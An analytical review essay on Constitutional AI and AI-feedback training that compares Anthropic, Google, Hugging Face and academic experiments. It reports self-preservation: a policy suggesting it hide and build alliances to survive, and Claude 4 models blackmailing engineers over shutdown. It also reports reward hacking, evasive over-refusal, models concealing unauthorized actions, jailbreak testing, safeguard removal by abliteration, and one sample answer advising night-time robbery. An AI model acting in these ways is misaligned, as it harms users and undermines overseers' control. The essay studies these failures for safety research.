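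Training for too long led to reward hacking. The policy's replies became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or included stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overwrought answers. The samples they read afterwards seemed better, but they did not formally measure the improvement. Still, changing a few sentences is much quicker than collecting new human labels.

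### One general principle or many specific ones

A year later the same laboratory tried a much shorter constitution. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) were concerned about assistants that avoid toxic language but say they want power or wish to survive. They asked whether a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a separate principle against each such trait. They worded this idea in nine ways, such as asking which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

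They trained three policies of 175 billion parameters, all from the same partly trained helpful model and on the same prompts:

- **Specific principles.** The reward model learned from 97,706 AI comparisons made with the 2022 harmlessness principles, plus as many human comparisons for helpfulness.
- **General principle with human labels.** The AI comparisons used the good-for-humanity wordings and different prompts, and the human helpfulness comparisons stayed.
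- **General principle alone.** The reward model saw only the good-for-humanity comparisons, with no human labels at all.

Crowdworkers found that the general-principle policy with human labels was as helpful as the specific-principles policy and nearly as harmless, even though none of its AI comparisons dealt with ordinary harmful requests. It was also much less likely to express a wish for power or survival. When asked what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, the specific-principles policy suggested hiding it, building defences and making alliances, while the general-principle policy replied that it would not deceive anyone to survive.

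The policy trained on the general principle without human helpfulness labels was as harmless as the specific-principles policy after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, but it kept becoming less helpful and turned evasive. Asked the same survival question, it said it was not designed to give advice on such matters and referred the user to human experts. By step 750 its harmlessness rating had also fallen, because raters were told to mark down evasion. Yet it was the least harmful of the three policies by predicted harmfulness score, so choosing by that score alone would have selected the least useful model.

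The general principle also made the model less willing to express opinions. When researchers asked whether it would make statements such as "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", it said no to nearly all of them, whichever side they took. That may suit an assistant, but it makes yes-or-no personality tests uninformative, because a model that always says no scores about 50%.

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a general principle leaves the meaning of "good for humanity" to the judge model, whose interpretation will depend on the language, culture and period of its training text. The approach also seems to need a very capable reward model, since the good-for-humanity reward models recognised the unwanted traits well only at 175 billion parameters. All of these tests measure what models say about power and survival, which may not match how they would act as agents.

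The study is a useful but partial replication of the 2022 result. It used a larger model and left out the revision stage, and the predicted harmfulness of the specific-principles policy still fell during training, so the original result is less likely to have depended on the revisions. But the researchers did not train a policy on human harmlessness labels, so the study doesn't show whether AI labels lead to a better policy than human labels do. The closest evidence is a comparison of reward models. On 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed which was more harmful, the good-for-humanity reward model chose correctly more often than one trained on human labels for both qualities.

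### Hugging Face's open recipe

Anthropic did not release its models, so outside researchers have had to reimplement the method with others. These attempts have mostly used models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and they change the method in ways that affect what they can show.

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) is the most widely copied version. The team used Anthropic's principles and about 42,600 Anthropic red-teaming prompts. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model with few safeguards, wrote the answers, critiques and revisions. The team then fine-tuned the base Mistral 7B model on half of the revisions, along with general chat data, and used the other half for DPO.

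The DPO data always treat the revised answer as the winner and the original as the loser, without a judge comparing them. This leaves out the AI comparison that gave AI feedback its name. It saves compute and needs no second model, but training pushes the policy towards the revision even if it is worse than the original.

The team tested safety with ten harmful prompts that were not in the training data. They tried each prompt on its own, with an added safety instruction, with a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to ignore its rules, and with both additions. The table shows for how many of the ten prompts the model avoided undesirable content.

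| Model | Plain | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional data, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional data, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The result points in the same direction as the original finding, but the test used only ten prompts. On the plain prompts, the constitutional model and the baseline differed in five cases, all in the constitutional model's favour. Five fair coin tosses would all land the same way about 6% of the time. The two constitutional models had identical results, so the preference stage had no detectable effect in this test, although there was room for improvement under the jailbreak, where both failed half the time. In Anthropic's experiment, the preference stage made a large difference. This is most likely because Anthropic's judge compared new pairs of answers from the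 fine-tuned model, whereas DPO on revised and original answers has much the same effect as training the model to imitate the revisions. With so few prompts, though, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Hugging Face found no significant loss of helpfulness. Adding a 15% share of the constitutional data raised the fine-tuned model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38. The team suspected that the score rose because Mistral-7B-Instruct, which wrote the revisions, was stronger than the model trained on them, in which case the gain has little to do with the constitution.

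The team also changed two principles so that revisions would turn down bad requests with sarcasm or humour, and the new dataset took on that style. One answer to a question about the best time to rob a convenience store mocked the would-be thief and then recommended going at night. The principles shaped the tone more reliably than the substance, and this recipe would train a model to produce such answers.

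*Contextual Constitutional AI* applied the same approach to a later version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, again pairing revised answers with originals for DPO. *Multilingual Constitutional AI* extended the method to eight languages with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and reports a 50% increase in harmless outputs after constitutional preference training. That increase is relative, so the absolute gain depends on how often the original model's outputs were harmless.

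### Llama 3-8B and the question of collapse

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, stayed closer to Anthropic's two stages. Zhang first trained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions on a public dataset of GPT-4 answers. The model then answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers using Anthropic's principles and revised them, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the results. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge chose between them. Zhang then trained the model on about 5,000 preferences using DPO instead of a reward model and PPO.

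The preferences in Zhang's experiment came from GPT-4o, a much more capable model than Llama 3-8B, whereas Anthropic's judge was the same general kind of model as the policy. Zhang's result therefore can't support a claim that a small model supervised itself.

| Measure | Before constitutional training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, HEx-PHI prompts | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
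| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The fall of 29 percentage points on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, is large and supports the basic claim that constitutional training makes a model comply with fewer such requests. Zhang compared only the starting model with the final one, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from imitating revisions and how much from GPT-4o's preferences.

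Most of the loss in helpfulness occurred in the second turn of conversation. This may be partly because the final model tended to repeat polite closing lines over and over, though Zhang did not test the connection. Zhang traced the repetition to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate. Anthropic had also mixed many helpful answers into the revision stage and human helpfulness labels into the reward model. Zhang describes doing neither, so some loss of helpfulness was to be expected.

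The paper concludes that small models may be unable to improve themselves and that self-improvement is an emergent property that appears only above a certain size. One run at one size doesn't support such a general conclusion, and Zhang identified a fault in the training data that cleaning might have fixed. Hugging Face had already seen a milder version of the problem, in which revisions began with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", and dealt with it by showing the model examples of clean revisions. Its 7-billion-parameter policy had no comparable drop on MT-Bench. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless repeats the broader claim, citing the Llama result as showing that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse.

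In Zhang's worked example, a user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer explains that bank robbery is a serious crime that nobody should celebrate. The other declines, saying the question would take an immense amount of research. GPT-4o preferred the excuse. That choice was defensible, because the principle concerned only which answer was less harmful, and neither was harmful. But Bai and colleagues had set out to remove this sort of evasion, and an attack success rate doesn't distinguish it from an honest refusal.

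### Does self-critique work in other model families?

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested whether small models can produce the critiques and revisions that the method depends on, but did not train any models. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised the answers and rewrote them. The researchers first weakened the models' existing safeguards by "abliteration", which removes the direction in a network's internal activity most associated with refusing. Otherwise, a model might have refused at the outset and left nothing to revise.

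The two models built on Llama improved the most. One of them, a version trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1, removed all harmful content in several of the six categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less and often failed to identify harmful answers. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but only added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

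Removing the safeguards did not affect the models equally, so this difference may not come from the model families themselves. Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while Llama 3.1's fell by less than a point. Qwen2.5 could still classify harmful situations when given multiple-choice options. Chacón Menke and Tan suggest that the procedure had disrupted the model's ability to apply what it knew. A Qwen model with its safeguards intact might produce much better critiques.

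The study does support the warning that fine-tuning a model on its own revisions teaches harmful behaviour if those revisions are still harmful. A recipe that automatically labels each revision as the better answer has no step to detect such cases. A judge that compares answers independently could catch some of them.

The open experiments make it fairly credible that constitutional training reduces harmful answers in small models. They are much weaker evidence for Anthropic's more ambitious claim that AI labels for harmlessness can do as well as human ones or better, because neither Hugging Face nor Zhang trained a comparison model on human harmlessness labels or asked people to rate conversations on a large scale. Lee and colleagues at Google did both, and their AI-feedback policy reached a harmless rate of 88%.

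Developers have also adopted the approach with their own principles. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* gives the example of Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative whose principles come from Swiss constitutional values. This example shows that developers can adapt the approach, but not how much it improves a model's safety.

### Beyond harmless conversation

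All of these results concern conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. By 2025, Anthropic's models were also working as agents, reading email and using software, and some misbehaved in ways their training had not covered. In one fictional test scenario, Claude 4 models that learned engineers were about to shut them down sometimes blackmailed one of the engineers with material they had found.

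Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. The researchers concluded that this training had left a gap rather than taught bad behaviour, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AI. Further reinforcement learning for harmlessness reduced the bad behaviour, which is hard to explain if that training had caused it.

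The team tried the obvious remedy of training on similar situations. They generated scenarios in which Claude could reach a goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't use them. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the team chose transcripts using the reward model from Claude's normal training, the result was even worse. The researchers think this reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations. In AI feedback generally, a reward model that scores chats well may be a poor guide once the policy starts doing a different kind of work.

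Transcripts in which Claude reasoned about the ethics of its choice worked far better, reducing the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios close to the test mostly taught the models to handle one kind of situation, and it did not improve their results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour.

A smaller, different dataset generalised better. In it, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gives advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test scores as much as 85 million tokens of the closely matched scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the data and was then trained on it, so a stronger teacher does not explain the gain.

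In the last step of producing this dataset, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better, much like the revision step in the 2022 paper. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. This is probably the best recent evidence for the revision half of Constitutional AI, and it comes from a much more capable model than the 2022 one.

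Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In related runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Varying the reinforcement learning had a smaller effect. When the team added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat tasks and changed the background instructions, scores on the agent tests improved faster.

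These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, which was quicker to repeat, although the team says the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. The experiments also relied on Anthropic's own models, data and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say replication by other laboratories is still needed.

Related work supports part of the finding. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models generalised to different values. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* describes a test on models with 120 billion parameters, far larger than any in the open replications. Models trained on documents based on Anthropic's constitution blackmailed less than a control, but the advantage did not last in situations involving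 pressure or conflict.

In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study the inside of its models, partly to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. One worry is that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 are better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. An AI judge that scores only a model's written output would have the same limitation. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and computer systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A harmlessness score from chat conversations would have given little warning of either behaviour.

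## Does AI feedback match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue?

The main evidence that AI labels can replace human ones comes from a Google comparison by Lee and colleagues (ICML 2024). They trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then asked people to rate both. Raters had no clear preference on summarisation or helpful dialogue, and the AI-feedback policy did better on harmless dialogue. The paper has become the standard citation for the claim that AI feedback is as good as human feedback, but its results support a weaker claim.

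### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Both policies learned from the same pairs of answers. The summary pairs came from a public OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the dialogue pairs came from two Anthropic datasets, each with more than 40,000 training examples. One reward model learned from the original human labels, and the other from new labels by PaLM 2 L, the largest version of Google's model. The reward models and the policies were all copies of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version.

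This is a cleaner design than Anthropic's in 2022, because both policies started from the same checkpoint. But the AI-feedback policy still depended partly on human labels. Lee and colleagues chose the judge's prompt for each task by checking how well the judge agreed with people on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. They also chose each summary reward model's starting weights by its accuracy on human preferences, so the two reward models began from different weights.

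| Measure | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback over SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback over SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI over human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback over SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback over SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI over human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless rate: SFT | 64% | 64% |
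| Harmless rate: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless rate: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

Raters also preferred both policies' summaries to those written by Reddit users, 79% of the time for AI feedback and 80% for human feedback. The researchers noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that the post never gave, while the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

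Adjusting for length removes more than half of the gain on summaries. The AI-feedback policy's win rate falls from 71% to 59%, where 50% is an even split. Human feedback loses about as much, so the adjustment weakens the claim that either method greatly improves summaries but has less effect on the claim that the two are similar. It changes the results on helpful dialogue very little.

The adjusted figure of 47% for AI against human feedback is a little odd, because the adjustment moved the result by three points even though the two policies' summaries were almost equally long. Some of that movement is probably error in the adjustment method.

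### "Not significantly different" is weaker than "equal"

Lee and colleagues report that the win rate between the two policies did not differ significantly from 50%. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with small differences in either direction. People rated roughly 2,000 sets of answers across all of the paper's experiments, so each comparison rests on only some of them. If 500 sets applied to the summary comparison, and each counted once, the 95% margin of error around 50% would be about 4 points, so a true preference of 54 to 46 for human feedback would not be surprising.

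Showing that two methods are equal takes a different test. Researchers decide in advance the largest gap they would consider negligible, then check that the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls within that limit. If they would ignore a gap of 5 points, they need about 860 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing, even when the policies really are equal. For a gap of 2 points, they need about 5,400. Lee and colleagues tested only for a difference.

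The two-point gap between AI and human feedback is smaller than some of the differences between repeated measurements of one recipe in the same study. The AI-feedback policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time in the main comparison, but a policy trained by what appears to be the same recipe won 67% of the time in a later experiment on prompts. The human-feedback policy scored 73% in one set of ratings and 74% in another, or 61% and 67% after length adjustment.

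The harmlessness result is stronger statistically. The 12-point lead over human feedback is significant, and adjusting for length slightly increases it. But raters only marked each answer as harmless or harmful, so a policy that refused more often could have gained the same lead. The experiment shows that AI labels reduced harmful answers more than these particular human labels did, but not that the resulting assistant was better overall.

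The policy's small size could also have hidden a real difference between the two methods. If PaLM 2 XS can learn only a limited amount from preference labels, better labels would not have produced better summaries. A language model also helped choose which checkpoints the raters saw, which may have favoured the policy trained on a language model's preferences. Nobody outside Google can inspect the trained models, and the experiment covered only one model family.

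### Where AI labels added little

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset gets much less attention than the other three. Neither AI nor human labels measurably improved the policy on it, so a tie there is poor evidence for AI labels.

Lee and colleagues also expected that a better prompt for the judge would help, and they tried eleven on summaries. The differences were mostly small:

| Judge's prompt | Agreement on summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
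|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions, written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short instructions, two solved examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt improved on the plainest one by less than 3 points on every task, and no single prompt was best on all of them. Solved examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples with detailed instructions reduced agreement to 69.8%. To check whether they had picked a bad example, the researchers tried ten different ones at random, but none beat the prompt without examples. Sampling 16 pieces of reasoning and averaging the verdicts, which often helps on mathematics problems, also reduced agreement, from 78.0% to 72.8% at the highest sampling temperature,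 possibly because the more random reasoning contained more mistakes.

A small improvement in agreement may still matter after training. Raters preferred the policy trained with the best summary prompt to the one trained with the plainest prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. This comparison covers only one pair of policies, and Lee and colleagues say it can't settle the question.

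### What the cost estimate assumes

The estimate of $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one depends on a few choices. Lee and colleagues priced the AI label using GPT-4, although their own judge was PaLM 2. Each query has about 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning, and each pair needs two queries because of the order effect:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.057.$$

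The cost estimate for human labels applies Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words in an average post with two summaries. Labelling all 92,000 pairs would cost about $5,500 with the AI judge and $62,000 with people. These figures exclude training the annotators, hiring experts and setting up either system.

Other teams found larger cost gaps. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of a thousand comparisons at $300 from humans and $12 from its AI evaluator. In Tencent's *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), having ChatGPT rank nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32, while having three people label a single pair cost ¥6.3. The ratio depends on the task and the year, but AI labels were far cheaper in all three cases. The more important question is how much quality, if any, developers lose by using them.

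### The nearest thing to a replication

No direct replication of the Google experiment seems to exist. The closest work is *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which came mostly from Google DeepMind. It shares two authors with the earlier paper, and Lee and Phatale helped with the experiments. The team again trained PaLM 2 XS with PaLM 2 L as the judge, and followed the earlier procedure for its AI-feedback and human-feedback policies.

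Their own proposal was to make DPO work on fresh answers. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by a different model. In the online version, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, the judge picks one, and DPO updates the policy before it writes the next two. The judge thus always assesses answers that the current policy actually gives. Human raters saw summaries from four policies and picked the best:

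| Policy | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Online DPO, AI labels | 58% |
| Ordinary DPO, human labels | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning, AI labels | 3% |
| Tie | 26% |

The two policies that repeat the earlier recipe did about equally badly, which is consistent with the claim that they are similar. But raters gave most of their votes to online DPO, so the votes provide little evidence about which of those two is better.

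Guo and colleagues also used Gemini Pro, a later Google model, as an evaluator. It preferred online DPO to the human-feedback policy 87% of the time and to the AI-feedback policy 82% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates imply that AI feedback would beat human feedback in about 60% of direct comparisons. The human votes instead favoured human feedback, 6% to 3%. Gemini Pro may favour the style of answers that another Google model had rewarded, or both results may be noise.

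The policies differed in both who labelled the answers and when, so online DPO's lead does not show that AI labels are better than human ones. To separate some of these effects, Guo and colleagues trained another policy with online DPO, but took its labels from the ordinary AI-feedback policy's reward model instead of directly from PaLM 2 L. In comparisons scored by Gemini Pro, this policy beat the ordinary AI-feedback policy but won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with PaLM 2 L's labels. Both online DPO and labelling directly with PaLM 2 L therefore seem to help.

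Online DPO with live human labels is missing from these comparisons, and cost is the obvious obstacle. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples, to visibly change a policy's behaviour. At Lee and colleagues' prices, that many labels would cost about $170,000 from people and $15,000 from GPT-4. In practice, being available during training may be a bigger advantage of AI labels than their quality.

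Length again accounts for part of the gain. On helpful dialogue, the team trained three online policies that differed only in what they told the judge to prefer:

| Instruction to the judge | Average length in tokens | Human quality score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 | 3.26 |

The SFT model scored 3.19, so the policy with very short answers kept almost none of the gain. Some of that loss must be a real drop in quality, since a 40-token answer has to leave things out. The middle policy still beat ordinary DPO on human labels (3.44). Changing length through training is more informative than adjusting for it afterwards, and here it suggests that the gain came partly from longer answers and partly from something else.

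### Open models on the same three tasks

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), from the University of Sydney and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested the same three tasks in *Direct Advantage Regression*. They trained Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, evaluated the results with GPT-4-Turbo, and averaged them over three runs. Both Qwen models are openly available, and the evaluator comes from a different company than the judge.

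Their method has the policy write several answers to each prompt and the judge score each one. It then trains the policy to imitate its own answers, giving each a weight of

$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)} e^{A/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

$A$ is how far the answer's score lies above the average for that prompt, in standardised units, and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. The first factor reduces the weight of answers that have become much more probable than under the reference model. Of the settings He and colleagues tested, $\alpha+\beta = 0.05$ and a cap of 20 on the weight worked best. Ignoring the first factor, an answer only 0.15 units above the average reaches that cap, while one 0.15 units below it gets a weight of 0.05, so the policy learns almost entirely from its better answers.

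The table gives win rates over the starting model, with the average answer length in characters in brackets.

| Training | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, ordinary DPO | 67% (160) | 81% (275) | 78% (115) |
| AI labels, online DPO | 78% (207) | 90% (654) | 84% (45) |
| AI scores, PPO | 66% (146) | 73% (185) | 82% (29) |
| AI scores, RLOO | 80% (162) | 88% (379) | 85% (49) |
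| AI scores, Direct Advantage Regression | 98% (250) | 93% (362) | 86% (51) |

RLOO, a simple relative of REINFORCE, produced summaries about as long as those from DPO on human labels, but its win rate was 13 points higher, so length does not explain that gain. On helpful dialogue, though, online DPO's answers were more than twice as long as those of the human-label policy. The harmless answers shrank to around 45 characters, long enough for little more than "I can't help you with that." GPT-4-Turbo seems to have accepted the kind of curt refusal that Bai and colleagues had tried to train away.

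The algorithm matters at least as much here as the source of the labels. With the same judge, win rates on summaries ranged from 66% for PPO to 98% for Direct Advantage Regression, and PPO with AI feedback did worse than training on human labels on two tasks. He et al. have the same confound as Guo et al., since every policy trained on AI feedback received that feedback during training, while the policy trained on human feedback did not receive its feedback that way. Their results show that AI feedback works on these tasks outside Google's models, but not whether AI labels are as good as human labels under the same conditions.

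He and colleagues compared asking an AI judge which of two answers is better with asking it to score each answer separately and comparing the scores. The separate scores matched people's preferences more often on all three tasks for every model that gave usable results. Qwen2-72B's agreement with people on summaries rose from 71% to 75%. The largest gains were on harmlessness, where GPT-4's agreement rose from 56% to 79%. The smaller Llama 3 models refused so many of the harmlessness comparisons that the team couldn't report a figure for them.

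### An independent test in which human labels did better

A comparison in AlpacaFarm, which came out a few months before the first version of the Google paper, isolates the source of the labels better than either online study. Dubois and colleagues at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples and collected pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. They trained policies with PPO on different labels for these pairs, then had people compare each policy's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

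| Labels used for PPO | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 50% |
| Simulated crowd of 13 AI annotators, with added noise | 43% |
| None (SFT model) | 44% |

GPT-4's labels produced about half the gain that human labels did. The 5-point difference is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person. A judge can therefore agree with people about as often as another person does and still train a worse policy than human labels do.

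Dubois and colleagues designed the simulated crowd to imitate human inconsistency for research on training methods. They varied the models and prompts and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. A policy trained on these labels was no better than the SFT model. The noise was deliberate, so this result doesn't count against AI feedback as developers would normally use it, but it does show that PPO can fail to benefit from an AI judge's labels if they are noisy enough.

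The Stanford comparison may favour human labels, just as a shared judge and evaluator can favour AI labels. The same 16 crowdworkers supplied the training labels and rated the finished policies, so the human-feedback policy could learn their particular preferences, including a preference for long answers. In the Google experiment, the human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, and different raters judged the policy. That difference could explain why human labels did better at Stanford but not at Google. The tasks could also explain it, since general instructions are more varied than summaries of Reddit posts. A fair test would use new human labels from one group and have a separate group rate the policies.

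### When people prefer answers that satisfy them less

Tencent's study raises a different problem, that a higher win rate may not mean more answers are good. Tencent's researchers trained a Chinese and English version of Llama 2 13B on ChatGPT's preferences. They then gave human reviewers 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories and asked which answer they preferred and whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

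| Policy | Preferred to the SFT model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 62.9% |
| AI feedback, early in training | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| AI feedback, middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| AI feedback, late | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| AI feedback with checked answers, middle | 56.9% | 65.0% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new answers 58% of the time, although fewer of them were satisfactory. Li and colleagues at Tencent attributed this to style. On open questions, satisfaction stayed at 95% while reviewers preferred the new answers 85% of the time, mostly because answers that were already good had become more detailed. On other questions, the extra detail introduced mistakes. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the SFT model gave only that line, but the trained policy also quoted much of the poem and added an inaccurate commentary.

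The judge was the likely cause. ChatGPT's labels matched human ones on 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. For those two categories, the team then had the judge check each final answer against a known correct one, rank right answers above wrong ones, and compare the reasoning only among right answers. Accuracy rose to 80% and 82%, and the share of satisfactory answers rose above that of the SFT model. This version also included extra training on harmful prompts, so the checked answers may not explain the whole improvement. The checks also need reference answers, which people often have to write, so the method no longer relies on AI feedback alone.

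The fall in satisfaction from 62.9% to 58.3% is a difference of 11 prompts out of 240, which could be chance. A real decline is more likely given that satisfaction kept falling through training and the policy's average score on four standard tests dropped from 47.3 to 39.4. On summaries, the task closest to Google's, reviewers preferred the trained policy only 40% of the time, but each category appears to have had about 20 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate.

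Li and colleagues did not train a policy on human labels, so their study can't show whether people would have made the same mistakes as ChatGPT. But it suggests that Lee and colleagues' win rates don't capture every difference between policies. Raters can prefer two policies equally often even when one makes more errors, because a forced ranking misses errors that raters don't notice or don't mind.

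### Mixing human and AI labels

If AI labels are cheap and human labels are sometimes better, it makes sense to try combining them. Lee and colleagues tried the simplest version on summaries, training a reward model on the human labels plus additional AI ones. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, and raters had no clear preference between the two. The AI labels may have added little because the human labels already included tens of thousands of comparisons. The researchers suggested other combinations, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the new policy's answers, but did not test them.

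A more promising approach is to use human labels only where the AI judge is likely to be wrong. In *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025), people label selected comparisons and a model labels the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) extends this idea to groups of people who want different things from an assistant.

Their method estimates the error in each AI label by consulting several stronger models. Let $p$ be the probability that the small model doing the labelling gives to answer A, and $\mu$ the average probability from the stronger models. The estimated error is

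$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2.$$

If the small model gives A a probability of 0.8 and the others agree, $s$ is 0.16. If the others give A only 0.3 on average, $s$ rises to 0.46, and the comparison becomes a better candidate for a human label. The method can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly, and to groups that matter most for a particular use. Without such weights, labels that are accurate on average could still be wrong most of the time for some users.

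By using human labels for 20% of comparisons and AI labels for the rest, Ding and colleagues closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on the true preferences. At the prices in the Google paper, this mixture would cost about $0.18 per comparison, a little over a quarter of the price of using only human labels.

The "human" labels behind these results were themselves synthetic, which is a large caveat. They came from a dataset of invented user profiles with preferences generated to match. The trained policy was scored on how well it predicted those preferences, and no people rated its answers. Real people are less consistent, so a real human label would probably fix less. The AI labels came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger judge would leave a smaller gap for human labels to close. Because the method asks for human help mainly where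 models disagree or are unsure, it would also miss any mistake that the small model and the stronger ones share, such as a preference for long answers.

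## How much of the gain comes from copying a stronger model?

In most of the experiments described so far, the judge was more capable than the policy. When such a judge's preferences improve a policy, the policy may have learned something new from the comparisons, or it may have acquired some of what the stronger model could already do. A developer could instead train the policy to imitate the stronger model's answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared these two uses of a stronger model in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* and found that imitation worked at least as well.

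### Two ways to use GPT-4

The team took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers. For the AI-feedback runs, they first fine-tuned a base model on answers to 10% of the prompts. A judge then compared pairs of answers to the other 90%, and the team trained the model on the judge's preferences with DPO. For the imitation runs, they fine-tuned the same base model on answers to all the prompts. Fine-tuning on only 10% of the prompts probably did the AI-feedback runs little harm, because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first few thousand examples and hardly at all after that.

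The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. GPT-4 compared each finished model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

| Teacher | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Over 10 points above the baseline, except for Llama 7B |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as the row above, or better, for every base model |
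| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than imitating GPT-4 alone |

The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher, judge and evaluator. AI feedback did produce a large gain in the second row, where the policy was not trained on any answers by GPT-4, but there was a simpler way to get the same gain.

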